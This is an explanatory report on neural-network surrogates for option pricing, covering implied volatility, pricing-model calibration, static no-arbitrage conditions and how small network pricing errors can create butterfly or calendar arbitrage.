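# Reliability of neural-network surrogates for option pricing: arbitrage, calibration error and the limits of fast approximation

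## Options, pricing models and the networks that stand in for them

Neural-network surrogates for option pricing approximate slower methods of valuing options. Banks revalue large books of options many times a day, and many modern pricing models need a long computer simulation for each value. A network trained on the results of such simulations returns almost the same value in a fraction of a millisecond. Even small differences can matter to a trading desk, because a counterparty may be able to make a riskless profit by combining trades at prices that are each nearly right.

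### Options and implied volatility

An option is a contract that gives its owner the right, but not the obligation, to buy or sell an asset at a fixed price. A call is an option to buy, and a put is an option to sell. The fixed price is called the strike, and the time left until the contract ends is its maturity. *An Introduction to Options*, a bulletin for private investors from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, gives the example of a call on stock ABC with a strike of $70 and a December expiry that costs $2.20 a share. If the stock rises to $80, the owner can buy at $70, so the call is worth at least $10 a share. If the stock ends at $65, the owner lets the call lapse and loses the $2.20. At expiry, a call pays the larger of S − K and zero, where S is the asset price and K is the strike. This is an "American" option, which the owner may exercise at any time. A "European" option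 can be exercised only on the last day, which makes it easier to price.

Before expiry the value of the call depends on how far the asset may still move. The Black-Scholes formula, published in 1973, gives the price of a European call on the assumption that the asset moves at random with a constant volatility, meaning the standard deviation of its returns over a year. For an asset that pays no dividends the formula is

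C = S·N(d₁) − K·e^(−rT)·N(d₂),

with d₁ = [ln(S/K) + (r + σ²/2)T] / (σ√T) and d₂ = d₁ − σ√T.

Here T is the maturity in years, r the riskless interest rate, σ the volatility and N the cumulative normal distribution. Anyone can look up all of these inputs except σ. In the bulletin's example, the stock stands at $68 on 1 December 2014 and the ABC call has 18 days to run. With an interest rate of zero, a volatility of 20% gives a price of $0.47. Matching the quoted price of $2.20 requires a volatility of 50.7%. This is the option's implied volatility, the volatility that makes the Black-Scholes formula return the given price. The formula's price always rises with σ, so each price corresponds to a single implied volatility.

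Traders quote implied volatility because dollar prices are hard to compare. A one-year call costs more than a one-week call on the same stock with the same strike, even when neither is overpriced. Implied volatility removes most of the effect of strike and maturity, so all the options on an asset can be compared on one scale, where one percentage point is called a "volatility point". If the assumptions behind the formula held, every option on the asset would have the same implied volatility, but they do not hold. Since the crash of 1987, options on US shares that pay off in a steep fall have tended to have higher implied volatilities than options struck near the current price. A pricing model has to match the volatility surface, which is implied volatility plotted against strike and maturity.

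### Models, simulation and calibration

The market supplies the price of a heavily traded European option. A bank needs a model for contracts without a liquid quote, such as a barrier option, which lapses or takes effect if the asset's price touches a set level. The model should also match the prices of quoted options, since the bank will use those as hedges. Black-Scholes cannot do this because its volatility surface is flat. The usual solution is to let volatility vary randomly. In the Heston model of 1993, the variance (volatility squared) moves randomly but tends to return to a long-run level, and its movements are correlated with those of the asset. The model has five parameters, and a numerical integral gives its European option prices quickly. SABR, the standard model for interest-rate options, gives each forward rate its own random volatility and has a parameter β that sets how the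 size of moves depends on the level of the rate.

SABR owes much of its popularity to a simple approximate formula for implied volatility. Rensi, Rossi and Bianchetti (2025) note in *Learning the Exact SABR Model* that this formula can imply negative probabilities at high volatilities, long maturities and strikes far from the current rate. The exact model does not have this defect, but it requires slow numerical computation.

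Rough volatility models address a different problem. *Deep calibration of rough stochastic volatility models* (Bayer and Stemper, 2018) cites measurements in which the slope of the surface near the current asset price steepens roughly as T^(−0.4) when the maturity T shrinks towards zero. In Heston and similar models, the slope levels off. Rough models reproduce the steepening with few parameters by making volatility more jagged than ordinary Brownian motion, the standard mathematical random walk. Their Hurst parameter H is below ½, the value for Brownian motion. The drawback is that future volatility then depends on its whole past, whereas the usual equation solvers need a few numbers that describe the present state.

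Pricing an option under the rough Bergomi model, a much-studied rough volatility model, requires Monte Carlo simulation. The computer draws a random path for the asset's price under the model, records what the option would pay, repeats this tens of thousands of times and averages the discounted payoffs. The method works for almost any model and contract, but its random error shrinks only with the square root of the number of paths, so halving the error takes four times as many paths. The method a bank trusts for a given model, whether a formula, an equation solver or a simulation, is called the model's reference pricer in this report.

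No model is usable until someone has chosen its parameters, and this is the job of calibration: finding the parameters whose prices best match the quoted ones. With quotes at strikes Kᵢ and maturities Tᵢ, and weights wᵢ for how much each quote should count, the usual problem is to find the parameter set θ that minimises

Σᵢ wᵢ · [σ_model(θ; Kᵢ, Tᵢ) − σ_market(Kᵢ, Tᵢ)]².

An optimiser starts with guessed parameters, prices every quoted option, compares the results with the quotes, adjusts the parameters and repeats. Rensi and colleagues put the minimum number of calls to the pricer at the number of quotes times the number of iterations. The true count is often higher because the common Levenberg-Marquardt method also uses the sensitivity of each price to each parameter. When there is no formula for these sensitivities, the method estimates them by changing the parameters slightly, one at a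 time, and repricing the options.

*Deep Learning Volatility* (Horvath, Muguruza and Tomas, 2019) uses a version of rough Bergomi with 11 parameters and a surface of 88 points. Each step of a Levenberg-Marquardt search requires pricing 12 surfaces, one at the current guess and one for each nudged parameter. Fifty steps would require 600 surfaces, or 52,800 option prices, and would take about five minutes at the half second or so per surface that the paper's simulation needed. A bank would have to repeat the search after the next large market move and for each scenario in its risk calculations. This problem, which researchers call the calibration bottleneck, kept rough models largely out of industrial use for years.

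### Surrogates and market-fitted networks

A surrogate is a neural network that, once trained, replaces the reference pricer. The network is a function built from layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear steps, and training adjusts the weights until its outputs match prices from the reference pricer. Horvath and colleagues drew 80,000 parameter sets at random from fixed ranges, such as 0.025 to 0.5 for H. For each set they simulated 60,000 paths and computed a surface of implied volatilities at 8 maturities and 11 strikes. They trained a small network of 6,808 weights on 68,000 of these surfaces, minimising the squared difference between its output and the simulated volatilities, and kept the other 12,000 for testing.

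All the simulation happens in the offline phase, before the network is used. In the online phase, when the day's quotes arrive, the optimiser calls the network instead of running simulations. It can also compute how the network's output responds to each parameter with little extra computation, because the network is an explicit function that can be differentiated exactly.

The training domain consists of the ranges from which the examples were drawn, and training does not constrain the network outside it. Training also cannot correct the reference pricer, so if the simulation is biased or the model describes the market poorly, even a perfect surrogate reproduces the error.

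Researchers differ over what the network's inputs and outputs should be. The network in *Deep Learning Volatility* maps model parameters to all 88 grid points at once, so a strike between grid points requires interpolation. Bayer and Stemper's network also takes strike and maturity as inputs and prices one option at a time. Baschetti, Bormetti and Rossi (2025), in *Joint deep calibration of the 4-factor PDV model*, prefer this pointwise form because a desk can use it to price any contract directly. A surrogate differs from a network that is trained to satisfy the pricing equation itself. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) compares the two for Black-Scholes. Its equation-based network needs no training prices, while its surrogate needs many but then covers a range of volatilities, interest rates and strikes without solving the problem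 again.

Other networks, called market-fitted, have no pricing model behind them and train on quoted option prices. *Fast, Reliable, and Error-Bounded Option Pricing with Pretrained Neural Networks* (van den Berg, 2026) treats the distinction between these networks and surrogates as the main division in the field. The distinction determines what "error" means. A surrogate can be checked against its reference pricer at any input, to within the simulation's random error. A market-fitted network can be checked only against quotes, which exist only at certain strikes and maturities, have a bid-ask spread, and may contain mistakes that the network then learns. Comparing a Heston surrogate with market quotes therefore mixes two sources of error, since a large gap may come from the Heston model rather than the network.

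Networks fitted to market prices came first. In *A Nonparametric Approach to Pricing and Hedging Derivative Securities via Learning Networks*, Hutchinson, Lo and Poggio (1994) simulated two years of daily Black-Scholes prices and found that networks could recover the formula well enough to price and hedge new options. They then fitted networks to options on S&P 500 futures from 1987 to 1991, and in many cases these did better than a simple application of Black-Scholes. They cautioned that the method needs a great deal of price history, which rules out thinly traded contracts, and that where the asset's behaviour is well understood and a formula exists, the formula will almost always do better.

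Researchers did not apply networks to the calibration bottleneck until more than twenty years later. In June 2017 Hernandez, in *Model calibration with neural networks*, trained a network to do the whole calibration in a single step. It took the yield curve and 156 quotes for sterling swaptions (options to enter an interest-rate swap) and returned the two parameters of the Hull-White interest-rate model. The 891 days of historical data were far too few to train on, so Hernandez generated 150,000 artificial examples by drawing parameters and pricing the swaptions with the Hull-White model.

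Bayer and Stemper kept the optimiser and replaced only the Monte Carlo pricer inside it with a neural network, for the Heston and rough Bergomi models. Horvath and colleagues argued for the same separation. One reason they gave is that if the network only prices, what risk managers already know about the model still applies, and anyone can check the network against the pricer it replaced.

### What networks emulate now

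Work from 2025 and 2026 covers most of the main option markets. In interest rates, Rensi and colleagues trained a SABR surrogate for euro caps and floors, which pay out when a rate rises above or falls below a strike. They simulated the exact model instead of using the approximate formula, and produced more than 200 million training points with maturities up to 30 years.

For equity indices, Baschetti and colleagues emulate a model in which volatility depends on the past path of the S&P 500. They fit it jointly to S&P 500 options and to futures and options on the VIX, the index of expected S&P 500 volatility. Pricing a VIX option in this model ordinarily requires a second simulation inside every path of the first, so moving that work offline could save a lot of time. Surrogates also exist for rough Heston, including one described in *On options-driven realized volatility forecasting* (2026)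 that was trained on millions of synthetic prices. The commodity model in *Surface-Driven Stochastic Volatility for Commodity Options* (2026) comes with a network trained on Monte Carlo prices and tested on data from the COVID period and from calmer markets.

Some surrogates price contracts more complicated than European options. Ding, Lu and Cheung (2025), in *Deep Learning Option Pricing with Market Implied Volatility Surfaces*, train a network to price American puts and Asian options, whose payoff depends on the average price of the asset. The network compresses a whole S&P 500 volatility surface to ten numbers before pricing. The surfaces come from the market, but the target prices come from QuantLib, an open-source pricing library, so the network is a surrogate and its errors are measured against QuantLib. Cobb, Hao and Liu (2026), in *Neural Networks with Local Converging Inputs for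 Efficient Options Pricing Models*, run the equation solver on coarse grids and train a network to correct its output, for options on up to three assets and for barrier options under Heston.

The one-step approach of 2017 is also still in use. *Shapley-based Structural Analysis of Neural Calibration for Stochastic Volatility Models* (2026) examines networks that map a volatility surface directly to Heston or rough Heston parameters.

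### How a learned pricer can fail

Surrogates and market-fitted networks, which this report calls "learned pricers", can go wrong in four ways. One is by producing arbitrage, meaning prices that allow a riskless profit. Suppose calls with strikes of $90 and $95 are worth 4 cents and 2 cents, and a network returns 2.5 and 3.5. Each price is off by only 1.5 cents, but a customer who buys the $90 call and sells the $95 call at those prices receives a cent today and never owes anything later, because the $90 call always pays at least as much as the $95 call.

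Price error is the difference between the network's price and the price it is meant to match, which is the reference pricer's for a surrogate and the market quote for a network fitted to market data. The average error can be small even when some individual errors are large. Horvath and colleagues report a mean relative error well under 0.5% in implied volatility for their surrogate, but a worst case of about 25%.

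Calibration error is error in the fitted parameters. An optimiser using a surrogate finds the parameters that make the surrogate fit the market, and these may differ from the ones that make the reference pricer fit it. The risk is greatest where quite different parameters produce almost the same surface. In SABR, for example, β and the correlation between the rate and its volatility have similar effects on the curve of implied volatility against strike, so a small price error can make the fit attribute much more of the curve's shape to one and less to the other. If a bank then uses the parameters to value a contract outside the calibration set, the error affects that valuation too.

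Finally, the Greeks may be wrong. These are the derivatives of an option's price with respect to market inputs, and traders use them to decide how much of the asset to hold as a hedge. Delta, the derivative with respect to the asset price, is the number of shares to hold for each option on one share. If a network's price goes from one cent too high to one cent too low as the stock rises by 50 cents, the price errors are small, but the network's delta is too low by 0.04 on average over that range, so a hedge for options on a million shares is off by 40,000 shares.

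## What the absence of arbitrage requires of option prices

A static arbitrage is a riskless profit from options bought and sold today and held to expiry. Davis and Hobson (2004), in *The Range of Traded Option Prices*, make this precise: the trader receives money on entering the position, and no later cash flow is negative, whatever the asset does. The option positions stay fixed, but the trader may change the holding of the asset itself on a finite number of dates. Ruling out all such trades imposes a short list of inequalities on option prices, each of which follows from a simple trade.

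The inequalities below are for European calls. Those for puts follow from them, because a call minus a put with the same strike K and maturity must cost D·(F − K). Here F is the forward price, the price agreed today for buying the asset at expiry, and D is the discount factor, the value today of one dollar paid at expiry.

### Conditions at a single maturity

A call must cost at least D·(F − K). If it costs less, a trader can buy the call, sell the asset forward at F and borrow D·(F − K), keeping what is left of the loan after paying for the call. At expiry, the forward sale and the loan repayment together leave the trader with K − S, where S is the asset price. If S is above K, this is a loss, and the call pays S − K, which covers it. If S is below K, the trader keeps K − S. The call must also cost between zero and D·F, the cost today of having the asset at expiry. If it costs more than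 D·F, a trader can sell the call, pay D·F to have the asset at expiry and keep the difference, and the asset covers any claim by the call's owner.

Call prices must not rise with the strike, as they did for the $90 and $95 calls described earlier. They also cannot fall too quickly. Buying the $90 call and selling the $95 call pays at most $5 at expiry, so the pair cannot be worth more than 5D today. Between any two strikes, the fall in price per dollar of strike must lie between zero and D.

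The remaining condition involves three strikes. A trader buys one call struck at K − h and one at K + h, and sells two calls struck at K. This position, called a butterfly, pays nothing if the asset ends outside the two outer strikes. Between them its payoff rises to a peak of h at K and falls back to zero. Since the payoff is never negative, the price cannot be negative either:

C(K − h) − 2C(K) + C(K + h) ≥ 0.

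Call prices must be convex in strike. For three evenly spaced strikes, the middle price cannot exceed the average of the other two. For unevenly spaced strikes, the slope of the price between adjacent strikes must not decrease as the strike rises.

Small errors can break this rule. With a forward of 100, a maturity of one month, a volatility of 20% and zero interest rates, calls struck at 99, 100 and 101 cost about 2.826, 2.303 and 1.849, so the butterfly costs 0.069. If the middle price is 0.04 too high, an error of about a third of a volatility point, the three prices still fall with strike and stay inside their bounds, but the butterfly costs −0.011. The buyer then receives 1.1 cents for a position that pays between zero and one dollar at maturity.

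### Butterflies as probabilities

The butterfly condition also has a reading in terms of probability. In a model without arbitrage, a call price is the discounted average payoff under a risk-neutral density p, a probability density for the future asset price whose mean is the forward:

C(K) = D · ∫ (s − K) · p(s) ds, over all s above K.

Differentiating once with respect to K gives −D times the probability that the asset ends above K. Differentiating again gives

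∂²C/∂K² = D · p(K),

a relation that goes back to Breeden and Litzenberger in 1978. The second derivative of the call price in strike is therefore the discounted density, and a butterfly with narrow wings costs about h²·D·p(K). In the example h and D are both 1, so 0.069 is close to the probability that the asset ends within half a dollar of 100.

The error makes that probability −1.1%. It also makes the price fall by 0.483 between strikes 99 and 100 and by 0.494 between 100 and 101. The asset would then be more likely to end above 100.5 than above 99.5, which is impossible.

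Call prices must tend to zero as the strike grows without limit. If they level off above zero, the density's mean is below the forward.

### Conditions across maturities

Suppose that interest rates and dividends are zero and a two-month call costs less than a one-month call with the same strike K. A trader buys the two-month call, sells the one-month call and keeps the difference. If the asset ends the first month at or below K, the short call expires worthless and the trader still owns the two-month call. If the asset ends the month at a price S₁ above K, the trader owes S₁ − K. The trader can sell the asset short for S₁, pay this debt and have K left in cash. A month later the trader has to buy the asset back, but the two-month call caps the cost at K.

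A European call that expires just after a large dividend can be worth less than one with the same strike that expires just before it, without creating an arbitrage. Calls of different maturities should therefore be compared at the same ratio of strike to forward price, K/F, with each price divided by D·F, the discount factor times the forward price. This scaled price must not fall as maturity grows.

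The condition is simpler in volatility terms. Let k = ln(K/F) and let w = σ²T be the total variance, the square of implied volatility times maturity. The scaled Black-Scholes price depends only on k and w, and it rises with w. Gatheral and Jacquier (2012), in *Arbitrage-free SVI volatility surfaces*, use this to show that, when dividends are proportional to the asset price, a surface is free of calendar arbitrage exactly when

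∂w/∂T ≥ 0 at every fixed k.

Implied volatility can fall with maturity, but no faster than one over the square root of maturity. If a one-month option has a volatility of 20%, the three-month option at the same k must have at least 11.5%. Barski and Wiśniewolski (2026) give this form of the condition in *Implied volatility models without static arbitrage*.

### Durrleman's condition

Butterfly arbitrage is harder to recognise on a volatility surface, because convex prices do not correspond to any simple shape of the volatility curve. Substituting w(k) into the Black-Scholes formula and differentiating twice in strike gives the density of ln(S/F),

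p(k) = g(k) · exp(−d₋²/2) / √(2πw), with d₋ = −k/√w − √w/2,

where

g(k) = (1 − k·w′/(2w))² − (w′²/4)·(1/w + 1/4) + w″/2.

Primes are derivatives in k at a fixed maturity. The factor multiplying g is positive, so the density is non-negative exactly when g(k) ≥ 0. This is Durrleman's condition, which Roper (2010), in *Arbitrage Free Implied Volatility Surfaces*, credits to Durrleman's 2003 work. Roper proved that a smooth, positive surface is free of static arbitrage if it meets this condition and the calendar condition, its total variance is zero at zero maturity, and its call prices tend to zero as the strike increases. The last requirement holds if w stays below a fixed fraction of 2k for all large k. Roper also showed that a smooth, positive surface that fails any of these four requirements admits arbitrage.

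On a flat surface, w′ and w″ are zero, so g = 1. Raising the middle volatility in the three-strike example by a third of a point creates a small bump in w. Because the strikes are only 1% apart, the bump makes w″/2 about −1.17, which lowers g to about −0.17.

A curve without any bump can also allow arbitrage. Gatheral and Jacquier give a one-year example in SVI, a five-parameter formula for total variance that is popular with traders. The curve of w is convex everywhere, as every SVI curve is, yet g is about −0.03 at a strike about 2.2 times the forward, because the slope term outweighs the positive curvature there. The problem may therefore not be visible in a plot of the surface.

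Roper gives the correct formula for this test, as do Gatheral and Jacquier, but the version printed in Ackerer, Tagasovska and Vatter (2019), *Deep Smoothing of the Implied Volatility Surface*, lacks the square on w′ in the second term. For share indices, w′ is usually negative at low strikes, so the misprinted term would add to g there instead of subtracting from it, and code using the misprinted formula could miss real violations.

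### Local volatility and what breaks downstream

Banks often turn a volatility surface into a local volatility model, which makes volatility a function of the asset price and time, and use it to value barrier options and other exotic contracts. Bruno Dupire showed in 1994 how to read this function from option prices. With zero interest rates and dividends, the local variance (the square of local volatility) at strike K and maturity T is

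σ_loc² = 2 · (∂C/∂T) / (K² · ∂²C/∂K²).

The ratio is the price of a calendar spread divided by that of a butterfly, each taken to its limit. *The Mathematics of Volatility Surfaces* (Noguer i Alonso, 2026) writes the same ratio in terms of total variance w as (∂w/∂T)/g.

If exactly one of the two terms is negative, the local variance is negative, so the model has no real volatility to simulate with. In the three-strike example, the calendar term is 0.04 (20% squared) and g is −0.17, which gives a local variance of about −0.24. If g is zero while the calendar term is positive, the ratio is infinite, and if both are zero, it is undefined. If both are negative, the ratio is positive, so, as Noguer i Alonso points out, checking the sign of local variance misses a surface that breaks both conditions.

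Pricing errors can distort local volatility even when they create no arbitrage. If the middle price had been 0.03 too high instead of 0.04, the butterfly would still cost about 0.009, and there would be no arbitrage. But g would be only about 0.13, and the local volatility at that point would jump from 20% to about 56%.

### A finite set of quotes

Markets quote a few dozen or a few hundred options rather than a smooth surface, and a network often outputs a grid of prices. In both cases, the test is whether any arbitrage-free model could have produced the prices. *A note on sufficient conditions for no arbitrage* (Carr and Madan, 2005) shows that, with zero interest rates and dividends, such a model exists if no butterfly or calendar spread has a negative price. Davis and Hobson extended the result to non-zero rates and known dividends.

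At one maturity, Davis and Hobson's test adds a call with strike zero, which costs D·F, and joins the quoted prices by straight lines. The resulting curve must be convex, fall no faster than D per dollar of strike, and keep falling until it reaches zero. If the curve passes, they build a model that fits every quote. In this model the asset can end only at zero, one of the quoted strikes or one extra level above them, with probabilities that come from the butterfly prices.

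Davis and Hobson also found prices that no model can produce but that are not plainly exploitable, which they call a weak arbitrage. Suppose two calls with different strikes have the same positive price. If the asset can end above the lower strike, the right trade is to buy the lower-strike call and sell the other, at no net cost. If it cannot, the right trade is to sell either call, since neither will ever pay out. A trader who does not know whether the asset can end above the lower strike cannot tell which trade to make.

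Checking several maturities together is easy if each has the same set of ratios K/F. The prices must then pass the test at each maturity, and every calendar spread must have a non-negative price. Real strikes seldom line up like this, and a violation can then involve three options that do not all share a maturity. For example, with zero rates and a forward of 100, a one-month call struck at 100 cannot cost more than half a two-month call struck at 99 plus half of one struck at 101. Separate checks for butterflies and same-strike calendar spreads would miss a breach of this rule.

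*Detecting and repairing arbitrage in traded option prices* (Cohen, Reisinger and Wang, 2020) reduces the full set of no-arbitrage conditions to linear inequalities, each involving at most three prices. A day of currency quotes with 13 maturities and nine strikes rarely needed more than 4,000 inequalities. Exchange-traded euro-dollar options, with about 500 prices a day, needed 25,000 on average.

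### Static and dynamic arbitrage

Prices that pass all these tests can still allow a riskless profit. A flat volatility surface at 20% or 25% satisfies every static condition. But if the asset's volatility were known to be a constant 20%, a trader could sell any option priced at 25% volatility, hedge it continuously with the asset and keep the difference. This is a dynamic arbitrage, which depends on how the asset moves, while a static arbitrage depends only on payoffs. The static conditions guarantee that some arbitrage-free model fits today's prices, but not that the market follows that model.

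The distinction between static and dynamic arbitrage matters for networks that generate future volatility surfaces, for example as scenarios for risk calculations. Each surface in a sequence may be free of static arbitrage while the sequence allows dynamic arbitrage. If a generator always moved a flat surface from 20% to 25% overnight, buying options today and hedging them would give a sure profit. Noguer i Alonso states the extra requirement that the discounted price of each fixed contract must have no tendency to rise or fall under a single pricing probability. Static arbitrage is also easy to generate. Barski and Wiśniewolski prove that if normally distributed factors drive the logarithm of implied volatility, as is common in surface models, then outside degenerate cases each kind of static arbitrage has a positive probability at any given point.

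### When a violation can be traded

Traders buy at the ask price and sell at the bid, so many violations are not worth anything to them. The butterfly in the example uses four options. If each has a bid-ask spread of one cent, crossing half the spread four times costs 2 cents, more than the 1.1 cents on offer. Cohen and colleagues call an arbitrage executable if it still makes money at bid and ask quotes. They looked for both kinds in closing prices of currency options from November 2007 to May 2018. The four currency pairs with the most violations were these:

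| Currency pair | Days with arbitrage at mid-prices | Days with executable arbitrage |
|---|---|---|
| Euro / pound | 470 | 285 |
| US dollar / Brazilian real | 708 | 89 |
| US dollar / Korean won | 623 | 163 |
| US dollar / Mexican peso | 577 | 144 |

For every currency pair except euro-pound, the spread covered the violation on at least about three-quarters of the days. The counts of executable arbitrage may be too low, because Cohen and colleagues had to estimate each option's spread and used the widest estimate. But some violations are probably artifacts of the data. In the major currencies, many involved overpriced one-day options, which they suspect resulted from how Bloomberg cleaned its quotes.

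The type of violation varies by market. In the major currencies, nearly all violations involved more than one maturity. *Decoupled Probabilistic Forecasting and Arbitrage-Aware Refinement of Implied Volatility Surfaces* (2026) reports that in minute-by-minute data on options on the CSI 300, an index of large mainland Chinese shares, about 11% of butterfly checks failed on average, but almost no calendar checks did. It attributes the failures mainly to options trading at different moments and to thin liquidity. A network that fits such quotes perfectly will reproduce their arbitrage, and networks also create new violations.

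The violations in generated surfaces can be similarly small. *Arbitrage-Aware Probabilistic Multi-Step Forecasting of Implied Volatility Surfaces* (2026) measured how far the worst point of each surface had to move to remove the arbitrage. The average move was 15% of the median half-spread, but the largest was 240%.

The cost of trading the asset also matters, because the calendar trade may require selling it short part-way through. Gerhold and Gülüm (2016), in *Consistency of option prices under bid-ask spreads*, construct a case in which the short-dated call is far too expensive, but the asset's bid-ask spread is so wide that selling the asset does not raise enough to pay the call's owner. A wide enough spread can explain any mispricing of this kind, so they ask how wide it would have to be to explain the prices. For a heavily traded share or currency, the actual spread is small.

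None of this protects the bank's own systems, which usually work with a single price per option and no spread. An optimiser looking for cheap hedges at those prices will buy the −0.011 butterfly up to its limit. The local volatility calculation fails whether or not anyone could trade on the error. Calibration also suffers, because no arbitrage-free model can match prices that contain arbitrage, so the fit spreads the mismatch over its parameters. Cohen and colleagues therefore argue that reference prices should be free of arbitrage even where the market's quotes leave nothing to exploit.

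## Why an accurate network can still give arbitrage, and how violations are counted

Developers usually judge a network by how close each option's price is to its reference price. Static arbitrage depends on differences between neighbouring prices, which can be far smaller than the prices. A network can therefore be accurate on every option and still give a butterfly a negative price.

### How small errors make a butterfly negative

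With zero interest rates, a butterfly with strikes h apart costs about h²·p(K), where p is the risk-neutral density. Suppose each of the network's prices may be wrong by up to e. In the worst case the middle price is too high by e and both outer prices are too low by e. The buyer then pays e less for each outer option and receives e more for each of the two middle ones, so the butterfly becomes 4e cheaper. Its price can turn negative once

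4e > h²·p(K).

In the one-month example with strikes a dollar apart, the butterfly at strike 100 costs 0.069, so option pricing errors of about 0.017, less than 1% of the price of the option at 100, can make the butterfly's price negative. At strike 115, about 2.4 standard deviations above the forward, the butterfly costs only 0.003, and errors of about 0.00075 are enough.

Strike spacing matters most, because the tolerable error scales with its square. With strikes 50 cents apart instead of a dollar, the tolerable error at strike 100 drops from 0.017 to 0.004. A shorter maturity reduces the tolerable error in the wings, the strikes far from the forward. At one week instead of one month, the butterfly at 115 is worth less than a millionth of a dollar. Near the forward, a shorter maturity helps because the density is more concentrated there, and the one-week butterfly at 100 costs 0.144. For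 a given dollar error, the most exposed prices are therefore those on fine strike grids and in the wings, especially at short maturities.

Most surrogates output implied volatility, however, and a given error in volatility moves the price of a distant option much less than that of an option near the forward. On a flat surface this cancels the effect of the thin density. A small volatility error ε moves the price by K·φ(d₂)·√T·ε, where φ is the normal density, and p(K) is φ(d₂)/(Kσ√T). Putting both into the inequality gives

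ε > (h/K)² / (4σT).

The threshold in the example is 0.15 volatility points at strike 100 and 0.11 at 115, so the wings are only slightly more vulnerable. For a fixed strike spacing, the threshold is also lower at long maturities, about 0.006 points at two years.

But volatility errors are rarely uniform. Rodriguez Manzi (2026), in *Volatility Surface Reconstruction Using Deep Learning Under No-Arbitrage Constraints*, trained several networks to fill gaps in volatility surfaces. The three best had errors about six to eight times as large at maturities up to three months as at six months to a year. In two of the three, the errors were concentrated in the short-dated wings. The higher threshold at short maturities offsets only part of this difference, so the short-dated wings remain exposed to arbitrage even when the network outputs volatility.

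Calendar spreads are less fragile. They use two prices instead of four, so errors shift the spread by at most 2e, and the spread's value shrinks in proportion to the gap between maturities rather than the square of that gap. In the example, a one-day calendar spread around one month is worth about 0.038 at strike 100 and 0.002 at strike 115. A network would need errors of about 0.001 to break the condition at 115.

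The 4e bound assumes errors that change sign from one strike to the next. The errors of a smooth network usually change gradually, so neighbouring errors largely cancel, and arbitrage depends on how sharply the error curve bends. If E(K) is the price error at strike K and p(K) is the true density, the density implied by the network is p(K) + E″(K), which is negative wherever E″(K) is below −p(K). Suppose the error is a ripple one cent high that peaks at every fifth dollar of strike. At its peaks E″ is −0.01·(2π/5)², or about −0.016. The true density at strike 100 is 0.069, so the network's density stays positive there. At strike 115 the network's density is −0.013, and the one-dollar butterfly costs −0.011.

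### Does a network inherit the absence of arbitrage?

A network trained on an arbitrage-free model does not necessarily give arbitrage-free prices. Baschetti, Bormetti and Rossi (2024), in *Deep calibration with random grids*, argue that well-trained surrogates of the rough Heston and rough Bergomi models are not prone to arbitrage, because the models' prices contain none and the networks reproduce those prices very accurately.

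The exact models give arbitrage-free prices, but a network learns from computed prices, which can contain arbitrage. For the rough Bergomi model these prices come from simulation, and Baschetti and colleagues advise discarding parameter sets whose simulated prices have no implied volatility. Such prices lie outside the static no-arbitrage bounds, so some of the raw training prices did contain arbitrage. Simulation can still rule out butterfly arbitrage if the same paths price every strike at a given maturity. Each call price is then an average of payoffs that are convex in strike, so the prices are also convex in strike, however few paths are used. The random-grids method simulates in this way. Prices from a separate simulation for each option are not guaranteed to be convex.

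For the second premise, Baschetti and colleagues plot the network's volatilities against the model's, and the points lie almost exactly on the diagonal, even for surfaces the network was not trained on. The one-cent ripple would barely show on such a plot, since at strike 100 it amounts to less than a tenth of a volatility point.

The argument relies on the unstated and false premise that a function close to an arbitrage-free price function is itself free of arbitrage. If the ripple shrinks to a quarter of a cent and repeats every $2.50, the prices become four times as accurate, but the ripple's second derivative is unchanged, so the density at strike 115 is still −0.013. Repeating this step can make the price error arbitrarily small without removing the arbitrage. The conclusion would follow if the second derivative of the error were smaller than the density everywhere, but training on prices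 alone does not control that derivative.

Baschetti and colleagues also checked for arbitrage directly, which is better evidence than the argument. They calibrated to about 50 daily market surfaces and had the network compute a surface for each set of fitted parameters, with daily maturities from two days to two and a half years and a strike step of 0.01. They looked for call prices that fail to fall as the strike rises, negative butterflies and negative calendar spreads, and found no violation in more than 80,000 points. They report this for the version of the network with fewer inputs, which describes the expected path of variance with a short formula.

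The number of points matches one surface with the asset price scaled to 1, so the strike step is 1% of the asset price, as in the one-dollar example. That step is fine enough at long maturities but coarse at short ones. At two days, the test covers only about seven strikes. The strike range also narrows as maturity shortens, as it did in training. For an asset at 100 and a maturity of one month, it runs from about 84 to 109. At strike 109, with a volatility of 20%, a butterfly still costs about 0.02, so only pricing errors above 0.005 could make its price negative. The test does not reach strike 115, where an error less than a sixth as large would be enough.

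The 80,000 points in the check come from only about 50 surfaces, and neighbouring points on a surface have nearly the same error, so they amount to far fewer than 80,000 independent trials. If the surfaces count as independent draws, finding no arbitrage on any of them is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with arbitrage on up to 6% of days. The check is therefore evidence that this network is free of arbitrage at a 1% strike spacing, inside its training range and on parameters like those the market produced, but it does not show that networks in general are free of arbitrage whenever the model they approximate is.

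### Arbitrage from interpolation

A network that outputs prices or volatilities on a fixed grid needs interpolation to price options between the grid points, and the interpolation can add arbitrage. The grid in *Deep Learning Volatility*, for example, has strikes from 50% to 150% of the asset price in steps of 10%. At its shortest maturity, 0.1 years, and a volatility of 20%, only three of those strikes lie within two standard deviations of the current price, so the interpolation method determines most of the density's shape.

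Joining arbitrage-free call prices by straight lines across strikes creates no arbitrage, because the resulting curve is still convex, but joining implied volatilities this way can. Suppose the network returns one-month volatilities of 24%, 20% and 15% at strikes 90, 100 and 110, with the forward at 100. The three prices contain no arbitrage. The straight lines between the volatilities have slopes of −0.4 points per dollar below 100 and −0.5 above it. For a butterfly centred on 100 with strikes h dollars apart, this drop in slope lowers the price by about 0.0115·h, while the density adds 0.069·h², so the price is negative when h is small enough. It is about −0.0005 with strikes ten cents apart and +0.057 with strikes a dollar apart.

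The same problem arises at the edge of the grid. If a program holds volatility constant below the lowest strike of a downward-sloping smile (the curve of implied volatility against strike), the slope changes from zero to negative at that strike, creating another downward kink. Smooth curves such as cubic splines avoid kinks, but they can swing above and below the true curve between grid points. Baschetti and colleagues say one reason to distrust splines for this job is that it is hard to prevent arbitrage with them.

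Interpolating volatility across maturities can break the calendar condition. For example, if volatility is 20% at one month and 11.6% at three months for the same ratio of strike to forward, total variance rises slightly, from 0.00333 to 0.00336, so the two grid points satisfy the condition. A straight line between the volatilities gives 15.8% at two months and a total variance of 0.00416, which then falls to 0.00336 at three months. Interpolating total variance linearly avoids the problem, because a straight line between rising values also rises.

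A pointwise network needs no interpolation, but every strike it can price is a place where its own errors may cause arbitrage.

### Measuring violations

Most studies choose a grid of strikes and maturities, compute the price of each butterfly and calendar spread on it, and count the negative ones. The *violation rate* is their share of the total. It depends heavily on choices unrelated to the network. Adding strikes in the far wings, where the density is almost zero, can raise the rate, and so can moving the strikes closer together.

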